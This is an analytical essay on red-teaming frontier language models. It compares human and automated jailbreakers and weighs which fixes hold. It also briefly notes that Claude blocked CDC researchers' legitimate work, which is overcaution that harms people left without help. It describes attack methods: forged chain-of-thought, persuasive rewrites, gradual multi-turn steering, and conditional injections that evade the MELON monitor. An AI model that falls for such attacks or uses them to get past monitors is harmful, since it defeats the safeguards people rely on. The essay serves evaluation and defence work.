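How Anthropic defined its tests seems to best explain the Amazon bypass. Before the launch, the outside partner tested requests to plan attacks, develop exploits and evade defences, and Anthropic reported the bounty's results in terms of universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's standing bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, was also for universal jailbreaks. A tester who noticed that Fable 5 would repair code it had refused to review had little reason to report it, because this was neither a harmful request nor a universal technique. Willison had made a similar objection to Anthropic's earlier bounty for its classifiers.

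The categories also overlapped, which left an opening for jailbreakers. Anthropic's July list treats fixing simple or already known flaws as benign, finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, and finding flaws that other models can't find as high-risk. But fixing a flaw includes finding it, so the same work can fall into different categories depending on how the user words the request. A company that writes a separate set of test prompts for each category could pass every test without ever comparing a request to fix a flaw with a request to find it.

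This account leaves out the possibility that Anthropic knew about the behaviour and decided to allow it. The company says it never meant to block all routine defensive work. If testers had already seen Fable 5 repair insecure code, the tests didn't miss anything, and the disagreement was about policy. The definition of the tests also doesn't explain UK AISI's progress, since everyone was looking for a universal jailbreak.

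Mismatched generalization, in which refusals don't extend to everything a model can do, also fits the basic pattern. Both requests required the same skill, but Fable 5 refused only one, much as GPT-4o answered in the past tense what it refused in the present. Unlike the past tense, however, a request to repair code is a good sign of an honest purpose, so a well-trained model might reasonably treat the two Fable 5 requests differently. The published accounts also don't establish whether the refusal came from training or from a classifier. And a gap in training can't explain why thousands of hours of testing produced no report of such a simple bypass.

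The number and skill of attackers explain Pliny's claim better than they explain Amazon's. Pliny brought years of practice and an elaborate method, and by Anthropic's account got nothing that mattered. Amazon's researchers worked for one of Anthropic's partners and needed no unusual skill. The release did put the model in front of many programmers who routinely ask for code repairs, and some of them had probably done something similar by the evening of 9 June without thinking of it as a jailbreak. The researchers contributed by noticing that Fable 5 had refused a very similar request. Anthropic could help settle whether its own testers had noticed this too by publishing what the testers asked Fable 5 to repair before the launch and what the company decided after seeing the answers.

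## Do people or machines find more, and do machines find anything new?

Anthropic's testers and attack software spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5, yet Amazon's researchers reported a simple bypass within days of its release. This case doesn't show whether people or software find more, because outsiders don't know what the software found and Anthropic fixed before the release. Four studies have compared the two more directly, and their results appear to conflict. In one, people broke every scenario and software broke 69%. In another, software broke 84% and people broke 13%.

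### Four comparisons

The 69% comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 study that broke 12 published defences. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used several kinds of attack software. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 by planting prompt injections in material that an AI agent would read.

The contest and one of the automated attacks had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a defence with a particular model. In that attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, a critic model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after at most 800 queries. The automated attack broke 69% of these scenarios, while the human contestants collectively broke all 29.

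Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found that automation did better than typing prompts by hand. They studied the records of Crucible, a free website where people solve security puzzles by attacking language models. Dreadnode, the company that runs it, logged 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. People who automated at least some of their attempts on a puzzle solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for people who typed every prompt themselves.

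In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), an AI attacker did about as well against GPT-4o as expert human red-teamers. An experienced red-teamer at Scale AI first persuaded commercial models, which normally refuse such work, to help with jailbreaking. Each model then attacked others without supervision. It planned an approach, held a conversation with its target, got a verdict from a judge model, and reviewed what had gone wrong before trying again. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 97.5% on a public set of harmful requests. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues couldn't compare people and software in this way, because it gave people many turns and software only one.

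OpenAI reported the most lopsided result in July 2026, when Wallace and colleagues announced that GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and the people's attacks came from a contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contest worked, which helps clarify what the 13% means.

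### A crowd against one run

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people's 100% success rate is a group result. Up to about 500 entrants tried each scenario, and it counted as a success if any of them succeeded. The automated search had one run per scenario.

The study's appendix also compares the search with the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people broke fewer than the search did. By this measure, one run of the software was about as good as one dedicated contestant. But three people is a very small sample, and they didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

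More runs would probably have helped the software, since its results varied a lot from one run to the next. If every run had an independent 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, two runs would break

1 − 0.31² ≈ 90%

of them, and four would break about 99%. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others. In the worst case, the search would break the same 20 scenarios every time and never break the other nine. Longer runs look less promising than extra ones, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

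On the other hand, the contest made things harder for people. They earned more points for shorter attacks, and nobody told them that they faced a defence or which one it was. Their attacks scored only if the agent could still finish its user's task, a requirement the search didn't have. When the defence was a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which showed when an attack was getting closer to success.

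Some of the crowd's successes were extremely rare. People's success rate against GPT-5 behind one commercial filter rounds to 0.0%. If that pairing was among the 29, fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked. A company that hired ten good testers for a week could easily have concluded that it was safe.

### What the 13% counted

Entrants in Gray Swan's contest hid instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent would read. They usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged the reply. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

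Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including those entrants never submitted for judging, which gives an attack success rate of 3.2% (8,648 of 271,588). Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's figure of 13% for people is higher than any of these, so it must measure something else.

It can't be the share of scenarios in which somebody beat GPT-5.1, either. The organisers saved up to nine successful attacks per model in each scenario, and they saved 109 against GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so people must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least 13. That is at least 35% of the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds, and the true share was higher because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second round. If the organisers split the scenarios evenly between the rounds, people beat GPT-5.1 in at least 70% of the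 scenarios where they could attack it.

OpenAI's announcement describes the 84% and 13% as shares of scenarios, but in the technical paper Wallace and colleagues call them average attack success rates. They removed each attack from a dataset of human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write a replacement. The 13% is therefore probably the share of the saved human attacks that worked when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1.

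If so, the comparison is much less fair than it sounds. Of the 2,679 attacks the organisers saved, only 4% had originally beaten GPT-5.1. People had written the rest for other models, and attacks that beat the weaker models rarely worked on the stronger ones. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, for example. GPT-Red, by contrast, could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them.

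Another possible source for the 13% is the success rate across all 13 models, which was 12.8% of the attacks that entrants submitted for judging. This too is an average over attacks by people of very mixed ability, so we can infer little from it about what the best contestant could do, and even less about what the crowd could do.

Another result in the GPT-Red paper fits this reading. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack, with no chance to test it, did about as well as the people. A determined contestant with days to experiment should do much better than that, but an attack written for a different model might not.

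The comparison with people doesn't show that GPT-Red finds more than they do, but GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. Its 84% success rate is high, and it did much better than GPT-5.5 with the same testing tool.

### Persistence, feedback and stronger attackers

The problem with Mulla and colleagues' result is a different one, the way they decided who had used automation. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A classifier and two language models then sorted the rest, and the classifier relied most heavily on the number of requests. Someone who gave up after five requests therefore counts as a failure of the manual approach, while a script left running all night counts as automated.

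Persistence matters a lot on these puzzles. Only about 2% of attempts succeeded, and the median person made 18 attempts in total. Automation makes it easy to keep trying. But people who can write a script probably also know more about security, so some of the difference may be due to the person rather than the script.

More than half of the study's cases that involved automation (187 of 347) combined it with manual work. The success rate was 63.1% in these mixed cases and 76.9% in purely automated ones. People may have combined the two methods mainly on hard puzzles, so the lower rate doesn't mean that human involvement did harm. On some puzzles that rewarded creative reasoning, people who solved them by hand were about five times as fast. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people develop strategies and software carry them out.

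Feedback explains some of GPT-Red's advantage. GPT-5.5 improved substantially once it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. The contestants could see how a model responded too, but GPT-Red's testing tool can also return comments from judge models and the probability of each token in the target's reply. Zou and colleagues' search had the same kind of help in 2023. Outsiders attacking a commercial product rarely have this information.

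In the two best results for software, the attacker was also newer than its target. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked GPT-4o, which came out about nine months earlier. GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5, attacked GPT-5.1. OpenAI's o3 was the best attacker that Kritz and colleagues tried against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most robust models at the time, and it succeeded on 60.5% of requests.

This matters because a developer most needs to test its newest model, and it may have nothing stronger to attack it with. But an equally capable attacker can still be useful. Kritz and colleagues also had models attack copies of themselves, which worked much better with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 than with the older GPT-4o. The newer models seem to have improved more at attacking than at resisting attacks.

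### What is left of the disagreement

The table sets out the conditions of the four comparisons.

| Study | Target | Budget | Feedback | What counts as one success | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues (2025) | 30 puzzles, various models | No fixed limit | The model's replies | One person solves one puzzle | 47.6% | 69.5%, including people who also worked by hand |
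| Kritz and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o | Software: several rounds per strategy | Software: replies and a judge's reasons | The target answers one harmful request | About the same as software | 97.5% |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) | 29 pairings of a defence and a model | People: up to about 500 entrants. Software: one run of up to 800 queries | Both: the agent's behaviour. Software: also scores | Anyone, or the one run, breaks a scenario | 100% | 69% |
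| Wallace and colleagues (July 2026) | GPT-5.1 as an agent | People: a three-week contest. GPT-Red: repeated tests before it submits | People: replies. GPT-Red: also judges' comments and sometimes probabilities | People: probably one saved attack works. GPT-Red: one new attack works | 13% | 84% |

The figures disagree mostly because they measure different things. The 100% is for a crowd, the 69% is for one run of a search, and the 13% is probably for an average attack that someone wrote for a different model. A crowd finds more than a single run, a single run does about as well as a strong individual, and the average human attack does far worse than either.

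The remaining disagreement may be due to progress. GPT-Red came nine months after *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose search used a general-purpose model not trained to attack. By mid-2026 the best software could probably beat almost any individual at prompt injection, at least against models older than itself. It is unclear whether it could beat several hundred people. The only direct evidence is from 2025, when the crowd broke every scenario that the search did, plus about nine more.

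In all four studies, researchers also chose the attackers' goals, whether a forbidden request, a secret or a harmful action. In the two agent studies, they chose where the attack would go as well. Outsiders often contribute by noticing something that nobody had thought to make a goal. Nobody would have set "get Fable 5 to repair this code" as a challenge before Amazon's researchers tried it. A study that compares success rates on fixed goals can't measure this kind of discovery, which may be where people have their biggest advantage.

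### What counts as new

Software writes huge numbers of new prompts for known strategies, and AutoRISE showed that it can find effective new combinations. People disagree about whether it can find a new kind of strategy.

Whether machines find anything new depends partly on who it has to be new to. A strategy can be new to the software that finds it, to the company that owns the software, or to everyone. A company that wants to fix its model before release only needs strategies that are new to the company, so software that reinvents a trick hobbyists have used for a year is still useful if the company had missed it. Machines are inventive in the way the best human jailbreakers are only if they find strategies that are new to everyone.

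### The fake chain of thought

The best-known claim that a machine invented an attack concerns the fake chain of thought, which imitates a model's own reasoning. According to OpenAI's announcement, an early version of GPT-Red found this "novel class" of attack, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues are more careful in a footnote to the paper, where they call the attack "independently novel" when their software discovered it and credit Ye and colleagues with finding it in concurrent work.

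People had been using the strategy for some time. Entrants in Gray Swan's contest of March and April 2025 used it. That August, OpenAI held a public contest to find weaknesses in gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The contest drew over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Charles Ye, later the lead author of the paper on role confusion, entered with a partner. They submitted an attack called "CoT Forgery", which added made-up deliberations about an invented policy to the user's request. The two presented it at the closing symposium alongside the other prize-winners and honourable mentions, according to another presenter, ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

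The strategy was common by the time of Gray Swan's contest in late 2025, where Dziemian and colleagues counted 13,878 uses. Its success rate of 4.3% was the highest of the 27 strategies they identified. It worked even though the organisers had switched off written reasoning for most of the models.

OpenAI doesn't say when its software discovered the strategy. It says that it trained GPT-Red's predecessors over the six months before July 2026 and used their attacks to train models from GPT-5.2 onwards. This suggests the discovery came around the end of 2025 or later, after OpenAI's own contest had honoured the same idea. The strategy was therefore not new, and at least some people at OpenAI already knew of it.

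The attacking model may still have found the strategy on its own. It began imitating reasoning only after the defending models had learned to resist simpler attacks, as one would expect if it learned by trial and error. But it started as a language model trained on a great deal of text, and descriptions of the strategy were already public. OpenAI's account doesn't rule out the possibility that later training revived something the model had picked up from that text.

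Even so, a rediscovery like this is valuable, because OpenAI might have found the attack before the contestants did if it had run the same training a year earlier. The result is also good evidence that software can reach a strategy well beyond its starting point when the defenders keep improving.

People also contributed an explanation of why jailbreaks worked, which the software didn't. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly a model internally represented forged reasoning as its own. Across 626 jailbreak attempts, the success rate rose from 9% where this confusion was weakest to 90% where it was strongest. A developer that understands the cause can look for other attacks that exploit it, such as text that imitates a user or a tool, more easily than one that has only a list of successful prompts.

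### Where the ideas come from

Other software has mostly reused known strategies. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its search produced attacks using codes, foreign languages, poems, misspellings and fake system logs, all without specific guidance from people. An informal inspection of these attacks turned up no completely new strategy. This agrees with the AutoRISE results, where the two additions that contributed most were already known.

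The closest thing to an invention in that study was a response to a defence called MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time on one model without any information about how it worked. Given a full description of the defence, the search quickly found a way to make the injected instruction apply only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Conditional instructions are an old idea, but this use of them was specific to a recent defence. Software seems to be good at finding a way round an obstacle once someone has described it.

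GPT-Red has produced something similar. In one exercise it had to get a model to reveal a secret four-digit number, and it learned to narrow down the possibilities step by step. If each answer rules out nine-tenths of the remaining numbers, four answers identify one out of 10,000. Programmers have long used this kind of search. It is also tedious, which may be one reason software is more likely to try it than someone attacking a chatbot for fun.

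Human ideas still seem to help software most on hard targets. Kritz and colleagues let their attackers either choose their own strategies or use ones written by experienced red-teamers. For every attacker they tried, the human strategies made more difference against the more robust models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With good strategies to follow, even models without special reasoning abilities attacked well. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red is easy to steer with a few examples or a general description of a strategy. A company that hears of one new idea from an outsider can use software to turn that idea into thousands of attacks.

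Most human attacks aren't new either, so it would be unfair to compare software's ordinary output with the best human ideas. Dziemian and colleagues had language models label every submission in their contest, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions of strategies, and then reduced these to 27 categories. Promises of reward and threats of punishment were among the most successful, and researchers had written about both long before. But a new idea that appeared only once or twice would have disappeared into a larger category, so the entrants may have been more inventive than the list suggests.

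The same data raise doubts about how much a new strategy matters. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The average attempt used about four strategies, which blurs the differences between them, but no strategy stood out, while some individual templates did. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes. Pretending that a situation is fictional is one of the oldest jailbreak strategies, and on average it did little better than the rest, but this version was unusually well executed.

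That template came from one person, and the next three most widely useful ones came from three other people. The 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes, so high scores may have come more from effort than from skill.

OpenAI's rules may also limit what GPT-Red can invent. When it practises getting answers to forbidden requests, the training program rejects any attack that doesn't look like a plausible user conversation. This stops GPT-Red from earning rewards with nonsense. But a request written entirely in Base64 doesn't look much like a plausible conversation, and it worked on GPT-4 in 2023, so the rule might also reject the next unexpected format. People also still do more of the work on long conversations and images, where GPT-Red has had less training.

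### A test that could settle it

A fair contest between people and software would use a model and scenarios that neither side had seen. Every person and every run of the software would get the same number of attempts at each scenario and the same information after each attempt. The same graders would judge both sides, and human reviewers would check the successes.

The organisers should then report how many scenarios one, ten and a hundred people break between them, and how many the same numbers of independent software runs break. Suppose a typical run breaks 70 scenarios out of 100 and a typical person breaks 40, but a hundred runs together break 75 and a hundred people together break 95. The software would be the better individual attacker, but the company would still need the crowd, because the runs would mostly break the same scenarios. If a hundred runs broke 98, the company could reasonably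 rely on software for attacks of that kind. Listing the scenarios that only one side broke would also help, since a company that already has good software needs to know what people would add.

Testing for new strategies would take more work. Specialists could sort the successful attacks by strategy, without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them, and compare them with a dated catalogue of known strategies. Developers could also run an easier test on their own by taking a model whose training data ends before a particular strategy became public, training it to attack, and seeing whether it finds that strategy. One good test would be to set an attacker with no data from after 2024 against early reasoning models and see whether it invents the fake chain of thought.

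The last part of the test should have no set goals. Both sides would search a finished product for anything its developer would want to fix, and the developer would then decide which reports were useful. Scoring this fairly would be difficult, but it would test whether software can find a problem that nobody has described to it.

Much of what such a test needs already exists. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their contest with new scenarios and the latest models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan could let attack software enter a future round under the same rules as human contestants. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, so it would have to run the entry itself and take no part in designing that round's scenarios.

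## Do fixes hold against attacks nobody has tried yet?

People and software both find attacks that developers have missed. To close the gap, developers' fixes have to stop those attacks and also ones that nobody has reported. If OpenAI blocks one prompt and the next outsider can get past the block by rewording it, the company is hardly better off.

### Patching a prompt, a strategy or a cause

If the library's staff block the words "school play", they patch only one prompt, and a request for a radio drama still works. They could instead train the assistant to keep the murderer's name out of every kind of drama. That patches the strategy, but a reader can still get the name by asking for a crossword with solutions.

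A better fix would address the reason the play worked. Perhaps the assistant only checks whether a request sounds like a question about the ending. If so, the staff can add a check that compares each answer with the last chapter to see whether it gives the ending away. This should stop the crossword even if none of the staff has thought of crosswords.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse requests phrased in the past tense. It then refused past-tense requests it had never seen, but this doesn't show whether it also got better at refusing requests written as poems or in Zulu. Anthropic's June fix for Fable 5 was similar in scope, since the new classifier targeted the technique in Amazon's report.

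Developers rarely know for certain what caused a failure. They can get some evidence by attacking the repaired model with a strategy they left out of its training. If that strategy worked before the fix and now fails, the fix probably corrected a weakness the strategies share. Few published results include this test, so a low attack success rate after a fix may only mean that the developer has blocked the strategies it already knew about.

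### Why the attacker has to keep changing

Adversarial training ideally solves this problem:

min_θ E_x [ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ, a(x)) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x is a forbidden request, and a is an attack that rewrites the request. L is large when the model gives a harmful answer, and E_x is the average over requests. A is the set of attacks the attacker may use. The goal is to find weights that keep harm low even when the attacker picks the worst attack in A for each request.

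A developer with a fixed list of attacks minimises the average harm over that list, which is easier. The model can bring that average close to zero by learning to recognise the listed attacks. An adaptive attacker searches A again whenever the weights change, so recognising earlier attacks isn't enough. But even a perfect search covers only A, and the formula doesn't reward the model for resisting attacks outside A.

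Training on a fixed set of attacks has a poor record against new ones. Claude v1.3 had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play but still fell for other ways of disguising a harmful request. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, their adaptive attacker broke a model trained on an older attacker's prompts nearly a third of the time. The older attacker almost never broke a model trained on the adaptive attacker's prompts.

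OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of a set of known prompt injections delivered through connected apps. It resisted only 69.7% of a second set, which used largely the same format but contained stronger attacks and targeted web search and calls to other software. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model two generations later, resisted 100% of the first set and 91.0% of the second. A developer that tested GPT-5.4 only on the first set would have thought the problem almost solved.

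### What hardening did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that fake chain-of-thought attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections work on Sol. OpenAI's tests found no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

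OpenAI measures GPT-Red's success in scenarios that it kept out of training, so GPT-5.6 has learned more than a list of prompts. But GPT-5.6 had already trained against GPT-Red, which finished its own training beforehand and so never trained against GPT-5.6. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. The new attacker would probably find attacks that work, because OpenAI kept discovering attacks that broke its existing models as it put more computing power into its attackers.

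The gains also don't seem to have spread from prompt injection to jailbreaks. In one test in the system card, attackers probe the model over a long conversation and adapt their approach, using strategies from OpenAI's internal red-teaming. With the production classifiers switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that it is still revising this test and that the results are only a rough guide, but a large improvement would probably have shown up. GPT-Red had practised much less on forbidden requests than on prompt injection.

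For jailbreaks, OpenAI ran a separate automated search that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. The company tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI added further protections.

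That 0% is for one attack. UK AISI tested the same safeguards over several rounds, with OpenAI improving them in response to its findings, and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long agent tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

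UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety classifier and the exact wording of its policies, and could see immediately how the classifier had labelled each attempt. A criminal wouldn't have this access and would need longer. But a new jailbreak followed every round of fixes, which is strong evidence that the fixes didn't address whatever the jailbreaks had in common.

### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

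Anthropic's second-generation classifiers are the better example of fixing a cause. Attackers beat the first generation by scattering requests and disguising answers, and both methods worked because separate classifiers judged the request and the reply. The second generation dealt with that weakness by having one classifier read both together, but this needed 50% more computing power.

To reduce the computation required, Anthropic uses a probe of Claude's internal activity as the first check on all traffic. Claude computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The probe can be overly sensitive because a false alarm only triggers a stronger check, which the user never notices. That check combines the probe with a separate classifier.

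The complete system is practical for a company to leave on for everyone. It requires about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% more for the first generation. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, whereas the first generation had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

A probe should catch some attacks that nobody has tried. Ball and colleagues' proof concerned filters too weak to decode a message that the model can read. A probe reads the model's internal state after the model has decoded the message, so a new cipher or a rare language should hide less from it. Anthropic also says that attackers find it much harder to manipulate Claude's internal activity than its answers. This can't be true of all internal activity, though, since Ye and colleagues showed that forged reasoning changes how a model internally represents who is speaking.

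Cunningham and colleagues report that in 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an undefended model's. This is better evidence about new attacks than a score on a fixed list of attacks, because the red-teamers could try whatever they liked. The evidence mainly concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the subjects Anthropic built the system to cover.

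Some of the jailbreaks in these tests also damaged the model's abilities. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude's score fell from 74% to as low as 32%, which would make it of little help to someone trying to build a weapon. But the loss varied a lot between jailbreaks, so Anthropic warns that attackers could find a new strategy that preserves more of the model's ability.

OpenAI, too, added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that monitor the model's internal activity. When they detect a likely harmful answer, the system stops showing the reply to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. It missed about one in five cybersecurity cases, which may help explain why UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks for hacking.

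### Ten minutes and seven hours

A developer can also measure resistance to unknown attacks by timing how long an expert takes to find one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long.

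This ratio combines two kinds of progress. On the older model, the expert used an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes mostly reflect a known weakness that the company hadn't patched. If the company had patched it, the expert would have needed a different attack, and the ratio would have been smaller. On the newer model, the expert had to invent a complex attack. The seven hours are the more useful number because they measure how long the safeguards held against something new.

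These results still come from one expert test of one model. The test's success rate counts answers the model should have refused, even if they were inaccurate or a beginner couldn't have used them. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

The improvement was also very uneven. On one model, experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. Finding one for biological misuse took 30 minutes on one company's recent model and five hours on another's. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, attributes the gains mainly to companies deliberately investing in particular defences. Greater general ability didn't make models much safer by itself. In data from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, it accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

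The same model is jailbroken 30 times faster on another subject than on biology, which suggests that fixes for biology do little for other subjects. Some of the difference is deliberate, because companies build certain monitors only for biology. It is also easier to block a subject that few honest users ask about.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by the report. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the Institute's testers, after a model refused them, used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it explained how to make a lethal mixture at home. Tools like these make expert hours a less stable measure of safety, because safeguards that took an expert seven hours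 to break one year may take much less time the next, even if they haven't changed.

### Old strategies that still work

Developers have fixed many old attacks. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. 0DIN also has a financial interest in such counts because it sells a scanner that checks models against catalogues of known attacks.

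*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows more clearly which old attacks still work. This is the study that found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Five models from five companies judged the apparent successes, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. The table gives success rates per attempt, counting a whole tree search as one attempt.

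| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite of the request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, which revises prompts after each reply | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A tree search can send about two dozen prompts, so part of its lead over the fixed disguises comes from having more tries. Extra tries can't explain why persuasion also did better than the disguises, because both send only one prompt.

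Researchers had published all these methods by 2024, so none was new to Anthropic. Base64 looks much the same whatever the request, so a model can learn to recognise it. A persuasive rewrite uses a different story each time, such as a compliance team modelling fraud or a novelist planning a violent scene. The fixes for old disguises such as Base64 held up well against new requests, but Anthropic hasn't found an equally good fix for persuasive rewrites.

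Fixes may not last from one version to the next, either. Fable 5 was almost immune to persuasion but Fable 5.1 was not, even though tree search's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. The models also have different weak points. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models failed on close to none. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation.

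Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may have exaggerated Fable 5.1's decline. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The study also left out a commercial product's filters and monitoring, which would have lowered all the rates.

Cisco, the networking company, succeeded with a strategy that hobbyists were already describing in the winter of 2022–23. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that the company's researchers gradually steered conversations towards biological weapons and got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Success rates reached 88%. The article also says that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Its safeguards therefore failed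 to stop Cisco's gradual approach even though they were too strict for some experts.

Five turns is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's seven hours, but the two teams were probably looking for different things. UK AISI wanted one technique that reliably extracts answers about as accurate as those of an unprotected model. Cisco's researchers elicited information about biological weapons, which could range from textbook biology to real help, and 88% is their highest rate. Their results are good evidence that gradual steering still works on leading chatbots, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use it to build a weapon.

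### Pliny's withheld technique

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a technique that works on all the leading models and said he was withholding it. No developer or independent tester appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted his claim.

Part of the claim is easy to believe, because he has jailbroken many companies' models and UK AISI's record suggests that each leading model has some universal jailbreak. A single technique that works on all of them would be more surprising, because their defences differ so much.

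Pliny's claim is also ambiguous. When SecurityWeek covered his June announcement about Fable 5, Anthropic disputed that he had got past the safeguards that matter. The July technique might work on the models but not on the products, which add classifiers, or it might work only for fairly mild requests. Pliny could settle this without publishing anything by letting UK AISI test the technique on seriously harmful requests with every safeguard switched on.

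If the claim is true, withholding the technique keeps criminals from copying it, but it also keeps developers from fixing the weakness it exploits, and someone else may find the technique independently.

### Slowing attackers down and limiting the damage

No developer can be sure of stopping an unknown attack, so OpenAI tries to make attacks harder, detect them early and limit what a successful one achieves. Severe harm requires several steps to succeed, so it puts barriers at many of them. It reviews accounts, gives the most sensitive help with hacking and biology only to vetted users, and keeps running automated attacks on its models after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, block it and test again.

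A simple model shows when this works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the attacker's account banned with probability d. The chance of success before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If, for illustration, p is 0.05% and d is 1%, this comes to about 4.8%. An attacker who can open 20 accounts, with the same chance on each, would succeed at least once about 62% of the time, so a developer also has to make new accounts hard to get.

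For someone who copies a jailbreak that already works, p might be 90%, which makes the chance of success before a ban 99.9%. Only the first person to find the jailbreak has to search for it. Once they post it, the developer's best defence is to learn of it quickly and block it along with its obvious variations. If the developer blocked only the exact prompt, the next attacker would need just a few minutes to reword it.

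Monitoring may miss an attack that fools the classifiers, because the classifiers that block harmful answers also help decide which accounts to review. Earlier failed attempts may still reveal the attacker. Account bans do little against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. They do nothing for models that anyone can download, because developers can't monitor or repair the downloaded copies.

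GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but OpenAI admits that they also get in the way of harmless work. The company lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

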